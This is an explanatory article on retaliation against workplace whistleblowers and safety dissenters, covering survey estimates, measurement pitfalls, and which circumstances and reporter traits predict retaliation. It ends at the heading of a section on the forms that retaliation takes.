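# Retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns: who suffers it and which protections reduce it

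## What retaliation is and how often it happens

Retaliation, in workplace safety, is harm that managers or colleagues do to an employee for raising a concern. It ranges from exclusion and bad reviews to dismissal and blacklisting, which means obstructing a person's search for another job. It also affects other employees, who remember how their colleague was treated and may be less willing to speak up. Organisations often rely on employees to report problems such as a faulty valve, an unsafe ward or a falsified account.

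In 1978 the US Congress made it illegal for federal agencies to use personnel decisions to punish staff who disclose lawbreaking, gross waste or a substantial danger to public health or safety, and in 1989 it strengthened the law. Transparency International, in *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026), counted around 150 countries with some legal protection and noted that many people who expose corruption still face retaliation. In 2025 and 2026, several disputed dismissals raised the issue of retaliation at companies that build advanced AI.

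Published estimates of how often retaliation happens range from less than a tenth of employees to more than four fifths, mostly because researchers counted different groups of people and asked them different questions.

### The basic terms

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a worker who told her employer about a fire hazard. When the employer did nothing, she called OSHA and told her employer that she had. A few days later she asked to swap a shift, and the employer refused, though it still let her colleagues swap theirs. She kept her job and her pay, but OSHA treats the refusal as an adverse action, its term for anything that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. If the employer refused because of her call, the refusal was illegal retaliation.

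The worker made an internal report when she told her employer about the hazard and an external report when she called the regulator. A report to the press or another outside body would also have been external. Both reports made her a whistleblower, which means a member or former member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. This follows the standard academic definition by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, which Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021) quote in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a review of 217 studies of people's willingness to report.

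She was also a safety dissenter, an employee who objects to a decision or practice as unsafe, whether or not it breaks a law. Many safety dissenters have no lawbreaking to report. An engineer who argues in a meeting that a test programme is too short may be right and may suffer for it, but may not have made a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that meets a law's conditions on content, recipient and belief.

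That distinction matters a lot in the United States because most private employment there is at-will, meaning the employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. An at-will employer could lawfully have refused the shift swap out of bad temper, so the refusal was unlawful only because of its link to the call.

Laws also differ on which harms count. OSHA's list of adverse actions includes isolating, ostracising and mocking an employee. The statute for federal civil servants covers only personnel actions such as appointments, transfers, appraisals and pay, so an agency does not break it just because staff stop speaking to a colleague. Employees do not make this distinction when they answer surveys.

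### From noticing a danger to the reaction

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, including retaliation claims, surveyed civil servants in 1992 and 2010. Its report *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares the results and gives the fullest account of the steps between seeing a problem and being punished for reporting it. About 42,000 people in 24 departments and agencies answered the 2010 survey, a response rate of 58%.

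In 2010, 11.1% of respondents had observed, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous twelve months. Of these, the largest group named waste in a badly managed programme as the most serious thing they saw, and only 4.6% named the toleration of a specific danger to public health or safety. The figures that follow therefore describe people who report wrongdoing in general, and only a small minority of their reports concern safety.

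About 35% of those who noticed something reported it to nobody. A third told their immediate supervisor, and a similar share told a co-worker. One in five told a friend or relative, which was also an answer option on the questionnaire. Only 5.1% approached the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and 0.6% went to the news media.

Among those who reported, 42.5% said that others had identified them as the source. The Board asked this group what happened next and allowed more than one answer. In response, 44% said nothing happened, and 7.1% said management gave them credit. Another 28.6% said supervisors were unhappy with them, 13.3% said someone threatened them with reprisal, and 21.6% said they received an actual reprisal.

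In a group of 1,000 civil servants, those shares mean that 111 notice something, about 72 tell someone, about 31 become known as the source and about 7 suffer a reprisal, assuming that nobody punished the people who stayed unidentified. The risk of reprisal therefore looks negligible among all civil servants (about 7 in 1,000) but alarming among those identified as the source (about one in five).

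Those who suffered reprisals or threats mostly described social and bureaucratic harm. Shunning by co-workers or managers was the most common (63.5%), followed by verbal harassment or intimidation (54.3%) and a poor appraisal (50.3%). The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* found that retaliation can begin within three weeks of the employee's report and continue over the next twelve months or longer.

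Of the federal staff who perceived a reprisal or threat in 2010, 26.4% did nothing about it and 37.6% complained to higher management. Only 9.2% complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases, and 4.0% filed an action with the Board. The Board's case files would therefore leave out about 24 of every 25 people who said they had experienced retaliation.

### Three outcomes that do not move together

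Researchers can judge a protection, such as a new law, a cash award or a confidential hotline, by its effect on retaliation, reporting or harm. Retaliation is the number or share of reporters who suffer for reporting. Reporting is the number of concerns people raise or, better, the share of people who noticed a problem and raised it. Harm, which the protection ultimately aims to reduce, includes crashes, deaths, infections and fraud losses. Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others.

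In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), the share of American employees who perceived retaliation after reporting misconduct fell from 66% in 2020 to 49% in 2023. Over the same years, the share of witnesses who reported what they saw fell from 71% to 64%, and the initiative's researchers observe that the two rates tend to rise and fall together. They found the same pattern across work locations. Remote employees reported least (59%) and perceived the least retaliation (42%), while those who travel to client sites reported most (78%) and perceived the most (74%). One reading is that a workplace's retaliation rate can fall simply because employees make fewer complaints, particularly if the awkward complaints are the ones they stop making.

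The rate of retaliation can also fall while the number of people who suffer it rises. Suppose that at a hypothetical hospital, 100 nurses a year report hazards and 20 of them suffer retaliation. After the hospital opens a hotline, 300 report hazards and 45 suffer retaliation. The rate has dropped from 20% to 15%, but the number of nurses harmed has more than doubled. Whether the hotline was a good idea also depends on what the hospital did with the extra 200 reports, which neither figure measures.

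The retaliation rate can fall without any manager behaving better. Between 1992 and 2010, the share of federal whistleblowers whose identity became known fell from 53.1% to 42.5%. Among those identified, the share who perceived a reprisal or threat hardly changed, from 36.9% to 36.2%. Assuming again that unidentified whistleblowers escaped reprisal, the rate among all whistleblowers fell from roughly 20% to 15%, almost entirely because fewer were identified. Agencies seem to have treated known whistleblowers about as harshly in 2010 as in 1992.

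The link from reporting to harm is weaker still, because a report prevents nothing until someone acts on it, and employees know this. In the Board's 1983 survey, 69% of federal staff who knew of misconduct did not report it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that nobody would correct the problem. In 2010 the Board asked all its respondents what would matter to them in deciding whether to report. Danger to people's lives mattered to 97%, the prospect of a correction to 90%, and protection from reprisal to 62%. So even if a law ended retaliation altogether, many witnesses might still stay silent and many hazards might remain.

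Another weakness of report counts as evidence is that they also rise when a workplace becomes more dangerous. If reports increase after a reform, staff may be more willing to speak up, or there may be more hazards. Researchers can tell which only by measuring the hazards separately.

Many studies measure people's intention to report wrongdoing rather than actual reporting. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 53.9% gave participants an imaginary case and asked what they would do, while only 13.8% asked about past events. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people and found that personal traits, workplace conditions and the nature of the wrongdoing all had stronger relationships with the intention to report than with actual reporting. A protection that makes study participants say they would report may therefore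 do much less to help employees report real wrongdoing.

### Why published rates differ so widely

The two American survey programmes differ in whom they ask and what they ask, and each has produced several rates.

In 2010 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked employees whether, during the previous year, managers had subjected them to "some type of reprisal or threat of reprisal" because of a report. Among employees identified as having made a report, 36.2% said yes, and 21.6% said they had experienced an actual reprisal. The Board also asked the whole workforce about retaliation for whistleblowing. The share who had experienced it or seen it happen to someone else was 8.1% in 2010, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.5% in 2021, according to the Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023).

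The 36.2% in one article and the 8.1% in another both come from the 2010 survey, so the difference does not show that the researchers disagreed or that matters had improved.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative surveys employees of private and listed companies. Its newest American figures come from an online panel of 2,845 people surveyed between August 2022 and January 2023. Of these, 46% had observed misconduct, 64% of the observers had reported it, and 49% of the reporters perceived retaliation. The stated margin of error of 1.8 percentage points applies to the full sample. These percentages imply only about 840 reporters, so the margin for the retaliation rate is closer to 3.5 points.

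The initiative's worldwide survey covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries over the same months. Respondents could report any of 26 kinds of misconduct. In the median country, 46% of those who reported misconduct experienced retaliation after some or all of their reports. Someone who reported five problems and suffered retaliation after one of them counts in full, so the share of people who experienced retaliation is higher than the share of reports that led to it.

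| Survey and wave | People in the denominator | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Federal staff identified as the source of a report | Reprisal or threat of reprisal | 36.2% |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Federal staff identified as the source of a report | Actual reprisal | 21.6% |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2021 | All federal staff who answered | Suffering or observing retaliation for whistleblowing | 6.5% |
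| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US, 2023 | Company staff who reported misconduct | Perceived retaliation | 49% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 42 countries, 2023 | Company staff who reported misconduct | Retaliation after some or every report | 46% (median) |

Wording alone can change these rates substantially. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative has published three American rates for its 2020 wave. *Spotlight on ECI Research* gives 79%, *Stat of the Week* (2022) gives 82% for retaliation after some or all of a person's reports, and the 2024 report gives 66%. The 16-point gap between the highest and lowest is almost as large as the 17-point improvement that the initiative reported between 2020 and 2023.

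Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reported a rate of 44%, compared with 22% in 2013. When the rate then jumped to 79%, Skip Lowney, a researcher at the initiative, attributed this partly to a change in the form of the question. He also suggested that employees now find unacceptable some behaviour they would once have tolerated. The series 22%, 44%, 79%, 49% is best not read as a trend.

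Both programmes at least begin with ordinary employees. Other researchers begin with publicly named whistleblowers found in court files or newspaper archives, and they tend to find that most of their subjects lost their jobs. A worked example with invented numbers shows how both kinds of study can be accurate about one workplace.

Suppose that 1,000 people at a large company report a concern over ten years, and 200 of them suffer some reprisal, such as a bad review, a dull posting or dismissal. Twenty of the 1,000 become publicly known because they sue or a journalist writes about them, and the company dismissed 16 of those 20. A researcher who surveys everyone who reported a concern would publish a retaliation rate of 20% (200 of 1,000), while one who collects only the public cases would publish 80% (16 of 20), without either making an arithmetical mistake.

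The survey researcher counted any reprisal, while the researcher who studied public cases counted only dismissals. They also calculated their rates over different groups, which explains most of the gap between the rates. If the 16 were the only dismissals, 1.6% of all reporters were dismissed, a fiftieth of the rate in the public cases. Dismissal makes a case more likely to become public because it gives a person grounds to sue, a story that an editor will print and less to lose by talking. Milder reprisals, such as being left out of meetings, seldom make the news.

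The same selection distorts any estimate of how well a remedy works. If a new law prevented 8 of the 16 dismissals, and those 8 people never went public, the newspaper sample would contain 12 cases, 8 of them dismissals. Its dismissal rate would fall only from 80% to 67%, although the law had halved dismissals. If the law also protected half of the people who would have suffered milder retaliation, the sample would not change, because those people were never in it.

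Public cases record in detail how employers dismiss people and how losing their jobs affects them, which a tick-box survey cannot do. They do not show how likely an employee who speaks up is to face retaliation.

### What self-reports miss

The surveys also have problems, one being that employees decide what counts as retaliation. The Board's researchers listed several possible explanations for the high rates they found. Employees may think a report is protected, or a reaction retaliatory, when the law does not. Managers may explain an unrelated decision so badly that staff assume a motive. Or managers may really have retaliated. Researchers cannot tell from the answers which of these happened. Officials with no grievance of their own provided some corroboration. The Board asked agencies' inspectors general what they would advise someone they cared about deeply who was thinking of making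 a disclosure to an office like theirs. Twenty-four offices replied. Many would encourage the disclosure, but most added a warning about the possible consequences, particularly retaliation.

Surveys can also undercount retaliation. An employee may never learn that a complaint made two years earlier lost them a promotion, or that a former manager is giving them a bad reference. Surveys tend to miss the most serious cases too. The Board surveys current federal staff. It was puzzled to find that 8.9% of those who perceived a reprisal or threat in 2010 said they had been fired, since a dismissed employee could be in the sample only after being reinstated or newly appointed. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative surveys people who work at least 20 hours a week for one employer, so it misses anyone who was dismissed and is still out of work. Surveys of current staff therefore count snubs and poor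 appraisals much more reliably than dismissals.

Reverse causation is a subtler problem. Researchers may find in a survey that people who reported concerns were treated badly and infer that the report came first, when sometimes the bad treatment did. A manager may already have marked an employee down for weak work, and the employee may then report a hazard partly from resentment or in the hope of legal protection. Employers often make this argument, and employees often answer that the poor review was a pretext. Nicholls and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe whistleblowers as generally high-performing and committed workers. This is evidence against the employers' argument as a general explanation, though it cannot settle any single dispute. Studies of who gets targeted test the argument more directly.

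Retaliation can also lead employees to report a concern to more places. In an older American survey, the initiative found that 12% of people who took their concern to one place experienced retaliation, against 80% of those who took it to six. Persistence may provoke punishment, but an employee whose supervisor punishes the first report also has good reason to go to personnel, then to a hotline, then to a regulator. Researchers cannot tell which came first from a survey that asks about both at once, after the event. They would need dated records of each report and each reprisal, or a rule change that applied to some workplaces and not others.

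About 35% of federal employees who saw misconduct in 2010, and 36% of American company employees who saw it in the initiative's newest survey, did not report it. Retaliation rates leave these people out because they made no report that could be punished. The CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012), summarising a 2011 American survey, gave the share of silent witnesses who cited fear of retaliation as 46%. The law firm Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), based on a poll of more than 1,000 Americans, found that one third of workers feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and fear of reprisals does not measure how often they occur.

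This silence, which researchers call the chilling effect when it comes from seeing or fearing retaliation, can bias the published rates in either direction. If the people with most to fear stay quiet, those who speak up are relatively safe because they have tenure, savings or a friendly boss, and the measured rate understates the risk to everyone else. The measured rate overstates the risk of making a routine complaint if people speak up only about the gravest matters, where managers have most to hide. If a company frightened its whole workforce into reporting nothing, a survey there would find no retaliation.

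## Which employees are most likely to be retaliated against

Managers and colleagues retaliate against some employees who raise concerns but not others. To explain why, researchers have studied both the reporters (their age, sex, rank and character) and the situations they reported (who was responsible, how serious the problem was and what managers did about it). In most studies, the situation predicts retaliation better than the reporter's characteristics do. The evidence conflicts most over the reporter's sex and standing in the organisation.

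### Power and dependence

Much of this research builds on Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which starts from the sociologist Richard Emerson's definition of power, in which one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. For example, an employer has considerable power over an employee who could not find another job, but the only engineer who understands a plant's control system has considerable power over the employer.

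Near and Miceli described whistleblowing as a chain of four decisions. An employee decides whether something is wrong and then whether to report it. Managers decide whether to stop the activity and then whether to punish the employee. Near and Miceli expected dependence to largely determine that last decision.

Managers are more likely to retaliate against employees the organisation can easily do without. A valued employee can leave and take scarce knowledge with them, and other people are more likely to believe them. Near and Miceli therefore expected large organisations, which can usually hand one person's work to another, to retaliate more than small ones.

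Managers are also more likely to retaliate when the organisation depends on the wrongdoing. Near and Miceli gave the example of a multinational company that has to bribe officials to keep its sales offices open in a country. If managers can find no legal substitute for the bribes, they will resist change and have a motive to silence anyone who objects. But if an employee warns that a product injures people, managers may halt production because lawsuits after an external report could cost more than stopping.

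By 1996 Near and Miceli had added the power of the wrongdoer to their list of predictors of retaliation, since organisations may shield senior people. On this theory, a contractor who reports that a division head falsified tests of the company's best-selling product is much more likely to face retaliation than a long-serving specialist who reports a junior clerk's expenses fraud.

The theory is better at explaining when retaliation is useful to managers or has little downside for them than why colleagues with little at stake join in. Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011) suggested in *Why good guys finish last* that people may also retaliate because a report threatens their self-image, their group or their faith in the organisation. They may then persuade themselves that ordinary moral standards do not apply to the person who spoke up. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data.

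Near and Miceli also had little evidence in 1985. The one earlier test they cited used crude measures of dependence and gave mixed results.

### Pooled results

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled 193 correlations in an analysis of reporting and retaliation. They concluded that contextual variables, meaning the conditions in which a person reports, might predict retaliation better than the reporter's personal traits or the features of the wrongdoing.

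A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together. Whistleblowers could be split into two equal halves by how much support their managers gave them, and again by how much retaliation they suffered. If support and retaliation were unrelated, 50% of the less supported half would fall in the worse-treated half. With a correlation of 0.1 between lack of support and retaliation, the figure would be about 53%, with 0.3 about 60%, and with 0.5 about 67%, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.3 can therefore be real and useful to an employer with thousands of staff, but an individual employee can't predict much from it, because about 40% of the less supported whistleblowers would still be in the better-treated half.

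Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, reviewed 34 studies of what happens after employees report wrongdoing. Employees who met hostility from co-workers, supervisors or top management tended to report retaliation. Retaliation was also more extensive when the wrongdoing was serious or the wrongdoer powerful. Tenure, working hours and pay often made no significant difference. A 1982 study found more retaliation against older whistleblowers, possibly because they knew of more serious misconduct. Twenty-six of the studies included American participants, 20 of them exclusively, so the pattern may not hold in countries with different workplaces and laws.

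The link between support and retaliation is partly circular. An employee whose supervisor has cut her out of meetings will probably also say that her supervisor did not support her, so a researcher who correlates the two answers is measuring much the same thing twice. This is less of a problem for support from outside the organisation, which also seems to reduce retaliation less. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Park and colleagues in which help from government agencies and campaign groups made no significant difference to bullying by the whistleblower's coworkers.

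### The Australian public service

A pooled average also does not separate predictors that overlap. Whistleblowers who accuse a senior manager may suffer more because of the manager's rank, or because accusations against senior managers tend to be more serious. Brown and Olsen (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, separated such factors using a survey of staff at many government agencies.

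Brown and Olsen studied 913 employees who had reported wrongdoing of public interest. About 22% said they had suffered bad treatment as a result: 13% from managers only, 4% from co-workers only and 5% from both. Brown and Olsen used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome while holding the other measured factors constant. They analysed bad treatment by managers and by co-workers separately, with just under 500 people in each analysis.

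| Circumstance | Odds ratio, bad treatment by managers | Odds ratio, bad treatment by co-workers |
|---|---|---|
| The investigation went outside the organisation | 4.65 | No clear link |
| The report led to no improvement | 4.11 | 3.23 |
| The wrongdoing was directed at the reporter | 3.52 | No clear link |
| A wrongdoer ranked above the reporter | 2.72 | No clear link |
| The wrongdoing was more serious (five-point scale) | 1.80 | 3.49 |
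| The wrongdoing was more frequent (five-point scale) | 1.48 | No clear link |
| More than one person was involved | No clear link | 2.77 |
| The reporter's work group had fewer than 20 people | No clear link | 2.12 |

An odds ratio of 4.65 means that the odds, not the risk, are 4.65 times as high. Suppose managers mistreat 10 in every 100 whistleblowers whose cases stay internal, which is odds of 10 to 90. For those whose cases do not, the odds would be 46.5 to 90, or about 34 in every 100, which is a little over three times the risk. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 2.35 to 9.20.

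Seriousness matters more than it first appears from the table, because respondents rated it from 1 to 5 and the odds ratio applies to each one-point increase. A two-point increase would multiply the odds of bad treatment from managers by about 3.2 and from co-workers by about 12.

The results largely fit Near and Miceli's theory. Accusing someone of higher rank more than doubled the odds of bad treatment by managers. Co-workers treated people worse for reporting serious wrongdoing than for reporting something petty. This surprised Brown and Olsen, who had thought that colleagues might sympathise with the first group and resent the second. They suggested that serious allegations have worse consequences for the people accused. The finding on small work groups does not really contradict Near and Miceli's prediction about large organisations, because a team of eight may belong to a department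 of ten thousand.

In a separate survey, staff who had suffered deliberate harm most often held senior managers responsible (74%), followed by supervisors (53%), chief executives (31%) and colleagues at their own level (25%). Co-workers acted without any manager's involvement in only 7% of cases. One interpretation in the book is that co-workers need a manager's open or tacit permission before they retaliate.

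Many of the factors Brown and Olsen tested made no clear difference. Sex, age, length of service, salary, managerial status, type of contract and type of wrongdoing were not significant predictors of bad treatment in the main analysis. Among those who escaped bad treatment, 83% said that nobody or only a few people knew they had made the report, compared with 63% of those who suffered it. But confidentiality was no longer a significant predictor when Brown and Olsen accounted for the other circumstances. They pointed out that the few people who know usually include those most directly concerned.

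Brown and Olsen also tested the employers' argument that trouble with these employees began before the report. Whistleblowers who said that managers had treated them badly scored 3.82 out of 5 for initiative, against 3.85 for other whistleblowers, and both groups scored 3.89 for industriousness. The badly treated group had lower trust in management and lower job satisfaction, which Brown and Olsen thought were more likely to be results of the episode than causes. Respondents rated themselves after the event, so this is only moderate evidence. Appraisals that supervisors wrote before the report would be a better test.

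Bad treatment by managers varied much more with where a report went and whether it led to improvement, taken together, than with the type of employee. Of 410 employees whose reports stayed internal and led to some improvement, 20 (5%) said that managers treated them badly. Of 104 whose reports went outside and led to no improvement, 71 (68%) said so. These groups include people with personal workplace grievances.

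Some employees suffered even in the favourable situation. Managers treated 9% of employees badly when the report had to go through more than one internal stage, and 2% when one was enough. The rate was 19% among those who knew of no investigation and 4% among those who knew of one. It was 12% among part-time, casual and contract staff and 4% among full-time staff. This last result supports Near and Miceli's idea that replaceable employees are more exposed to retaliation, though it comes from only six people.

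Employees who reported wrongdoing could only partly predict how they would be treated. In another survey of about 210 such employees, those who had expected less support from co-workers were treated worse by them, with a correlation of 0.375 in size. At that strength, about 62% of the half with the lowest expectations would fall in the worse-treated half. For managers the correlation was 0.04, so expectations hardly predicted treatment. Employees know their colleagues, but they may not know that a manager was already aware of the problem and let it continue. Brown and Olsen did not see warning staff as an easy remedy, since those who learned of the risk might not report.

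The book's most debatable result is that employees whose reports had no positive outcome said they were treated much worse. Some may have been describing their disappointment with the outcome as bad treatment. Managers who want to bury a complaint also have reason both to find nothing and to punish the person who made it, so a failed investigation may result from their hostility rather than cause it. Brown and Olsen preferred the explanation that employees are exposed to mistreatment unless they are officially vindicated. They argued that disappointment alone would not explain why co-workers, who do not run investigations, also behaved worse. That is a good argument against disappointment explaining the whole effect, but the survey cannot show how much of it each explanation accounts for.

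### Women, men and rank

In the Australian analysis, women fared no worse than men. Brown and Olsen also cite a 1999 American study of federal employees in which sex, age, race, pay and tenure did not reliably distinguish those who suffered retaliation. The main contrary evidence comes from the US military.

Rehg, Near and colleagues (2008) found in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* that women at a large American base perceived more retaliation than men. The base had 9,900 employees, two-thirds of them civilians, according to INFORMS, the research society that published the study. The survey drew 3,288 responses, and 37% of respondents had observed wrongdoing in the previous year.

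Lack of support from others predicted retaliation against both men and women. Having little power in the organisation also predicted it for men, while serious wrongdoing and wrongdoing that affected them directly predicted it for women. Rank gave men some protection, but Miceli, one of the researchers, said that even women with significant power were not protected. This is a problem for the 1985 theory she helped write, in which an employee's value to the organisation should affect the risk of retaliation, whoever the employee is.

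The study is limited because only a third of the staff answered and it covers one organisation with an unusually strict hierarchy. An earlier study also found that women at a large military base were more likely to suffer retaliation, but it may not be independent evidence because it was probably the same base.

Experiments can isolate the effect of sex by changing only the objector's name. Wellman and colleagues argued in *When are do-gooders treated badly?* (2016) that observers judge junior objectors more harshly because people expect those with authority to object to dubious practices and juniors to comply. In *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?* (2023), Kundro and Rothbard asked whether authority protects women in the same way.

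Researchers ran four studies, some of which used existing surveys in which employees said whether they had suffered retaliation for raising matters such as health and safety, fraud or discrimination. Women in powerful positions reported more retaliation than men in similar positions. *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation* (Popovich, 2022) describes another of the studies, in which 451 participants did a group task over a chat program.

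Participants gathered ideas, using the internet if they wished, and then met teammates in the chat to develop them. One teammate was a computer script named either Kate or Kevin, whom the researchers described as having either high or average power. Kate or Kevin refused to finish the task on moral grounds, because looking up ideas online could lead to plagiarism. The researchers classed participants' replies as retaliatory if they scolded, disparaged or criticised the objector. One participant called the objector "a petulant little child".

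When the objection was a plain moral one, only the high-power Kevin escaped the higher level of retaliation, even though the high-power Kate used identical words. Participants tended to see powerful women who objected as lacking self-control. Earlier researchers had usually said that people were hostile to assertive women because they found them cold, but perceived coldness did not explain this result. Rothbard told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, that women retaliated against powerful women as much as men did.

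The experiment is good evidence that identical words can provoke different reactions, but weaker evidence about workplaces. The teammates were strangers, the offence was a grey area, and the punishment was a rude message that carried no penalty for the sender and did not reduce the recipient's pay. The experiment also had eight versions (two names, two levels of power and two wordings). If the researchers divided participants evenly, each version had about 56, a small number for estimating how three factors combine.

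Women may face an additional risk because their reports sometimes lead to less action. *Reject or Protect?*, which combines data on US federal employees with five experiments, compares responses to women's and men's reports of abuse at work. When a report had little corroboration, recipients took less action if it came from a woman. This disadvantage disappeared with strong corroboration, such as an eyewitness or physical evidence. The researchers measured action against the abuser, not retaliation. But if reports that lead nowhere expose people to worse treatment, as the Australian results suggest, women whose reports have little corroboration would be at greater risk even if nobody disliked them for speaking up.

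### Presenting an objection as concern for the organisation

In Kundro and Rothbard's second wording, Kate or Kevin added that plagiarism could hurt the platform and its workers, and that the team had to stop plagiarizing to protect them. Retaliation fell for everyone, and the differences by sex and power disappeared.

Rothbard and Kundro recommend that all objectors, whatever their sex or rank, present their concerns this way, and that employers train staff to do so and to recognise their own bias. Wharton's *Deputy Dean Nancy Rothbard Studies Whether Power Protects Women from Workplace Retaliation* stresses that women should not carry the burden alone. Applying the advice to everyone spreads the burden among people who object, but does not shift it to those who punish them.

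The advice is sensible for a first internal report. Following it adds only a sentence or two, and the speaker gives up nothing if the concern does affect the organisation. But the experiment does not prove that loyalty made the difference. The second message was also longer and gave more reasons than the first, and participants may have responded to that instead.

The advice to present a safety concern as good for the organisation is least useful where retaliation is most likely. Many safety dissenters are worried about patients, passengers or neighbours, and the organisation may profit from the danger, at least for a while. In the terms of the 1985 theory, the organisation depends on the wrongdoing. If an engineer objects that a cheaper part puts the public at risk, and the part will save the company millions, the engineer can honestly present the objection as good for the company only by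 pointing to lawsuits and scandals that may never happen.

Near and Miceli also describe case studies in which loyalty offered little protection. Most of the corporate whistleblowers Alan Westin studied considered themselves very loyal. They warned senior managers about practices that could get the firm into trouble, and managers rebuffed and punished them. Westin's cases were not a random sample, but they show that some managers will punish a person who speaks up in the company's interest. This is presumably more likely when the managers are responsible for the problem.

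### Whether external reporting causes retaliation

The strongest predictor of retaliation in the Australian analysis was an investigation that went outside the organisation. The 1999 study of American federal employees also found that those who suffered retaliation were more likely to have used external channels. The Australian predictor is the hardest to interpret, and these findings do not necessarily show that going to a regulator is the most dangerous thing an employee can do.

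There are at least two other explanations. Managers may punish or ignore an internal report, leading the employee to go outside. Near and Miceli expected employees to do this, and Westin's whistleblowers did. Or a third factor may cause both the retaliation and the external report. For example, accusing powerful people of something serious makes managers hostile and also makes a regulator the natural place to go.

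Brown and Olsen's regression partly addresses the third explanation because it controls for the seriousness of the wrongdoing and the wrongdoer's rank, as the employee saw them. It cannot establish the order of events. Most external whistleblowers in the Australian survey had reported internally first, and Brown and Olsen presumed that most were already in conflict with managers when they went outside. They thought going outside may then have made the conflict worse. At the American military base, women who had suffered more retaliation were more inclined to blow the whistle again through external channels, but this was not true of men.

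A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether punishment came before or after an external report. Suppose that 1,000 employees report a hazard internally and 100 of them later go to a regulator. Managers punish 135 of the 900 who report only internally (15%) and 50 of the 100 who also go to the regulator (50%). A survey that ignored the timing would make going to the regulator look more than three times as risky. Now suppose dated records show that managers punished 40 of those 50 before the employees contacted the regulator. Managers then punished 175 of the 1,000 after the internal report (17.5%) and 10 of the 60 who had not been punished before they went to the regulator (16.7%). In this example, an external report was about as likely to lead to punishment as an internal one.

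Researchers have seldom had records like these. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 30 measured everything at one time. The other four left three years between measurements, too long to show the order of events that may be weeks apart, and at least one of them followed companies rather than whistleblowers. Edirisinghe and colleagues call for more studies that track people over time.

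One piece of Australian evidence suggests that conflict often builds before anyone reports a concern outside the organization. Even among employees whose reports stayed internal and led to improvements, those who had to report more than once suffered more. In American data from the 1980s, whistleblowers who had to take an allegation to successive levels were also more likely to experience retaliation than those whose first report resolved it. Going to a regulator may sometimes provoke managers, but the evidence gives little reason to think that keeping a concern internal keeps an employee safe once managers have ignored it.

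### The predictors ranked

The ranking below is by strength of evidence that a factor predicts retaliation, whether or not it causes it.

| Rank | Predictor | Personal or in the workplace | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lack of support from managers and supervisors | Workplace | Found in federal, military and pooled research, though it partly overlaps with retaliation itself |
| 2 | Seriousness of the wrongdoing | Workplace | Found in most studies, but only for women at the military base |
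| 3 | Power of the wrongdoer | Workplace | Found in several surveys and predicted by theory |
| 4 | External reporting | Workplace and personal choice | A strong link, but retaliation often comes first |
| 5 | A report that leads to no improvement | Workplace | Very strong in one large survey, with doubts about cause |
| 6 | The reporter's own power | Personal position | Protected men at the military base and in the experiment, but rank and pay made no difference in other surveys |
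| 7 | The reporter's sex | Personal | Women fared worse at the military base and in Kundro and Rothbard's studies, but not in the Australian or 1999 federal data |
| 8 | Age, tenure and education | Personal | Small or inconsistent differences |
| 9 | Attitudes and work habits | Personal | No sign in the Australian survey that the badly treated were worse employees |

Sex ranks low because the findings conflict, but it could still have a large effect in some workplaces. The surveys may disagree because a military base, an Australian government department and an online chat differ in how much people defer to rank and how they expect women to behave. Sex may also matter mainly in combination with power, and a researcher who compares all women with all men will miss that.

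An employer can learn several of the higher-ranked facts on the day a report arrives, including how serious the allegation is and whether the accused person outranks the reporter. Brown and Olsen recommended that agencies assess the risk of mistreatment at that point. *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, a newsletter article from IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the Australian state of Victoria, covers follow-up research that Brown presented about a decade after the first study. The share of public-sector whistleblowers who suffered mistreatment appeared to have changed little between the two studies.

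## How retaliation is carried out in hospitals, engineering firms and banks

Retaliation often begins with decisions a manager can make alone, such as whom to invite to a meeting, and it can end with the employee unable to work in the field. The forms below follow the order in which whistleblowers tend to describe them. This order is approximate because few researchers have dated each step, and many employees experience only one or two.

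Much of the detail comes from Americans who sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 of them about 17 cases against drug manufacturers. Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the company they accused. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines the lawsuits of 897 employees who had complained internally before going to court.

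In about 80% of those 897 lawsuits, the employee described retaliation. Dismissal was the most common form (37%), followed by harassment (16%), threats (10%) and demotion (6%). These are public cases, so the shares are probably too high for whistleblowers in general. The interviews have a similar weakness, since all 17 cases ended in a settlement. A Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) post dismissed the study as a summary of conversations.

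### Exclusion and lost duties

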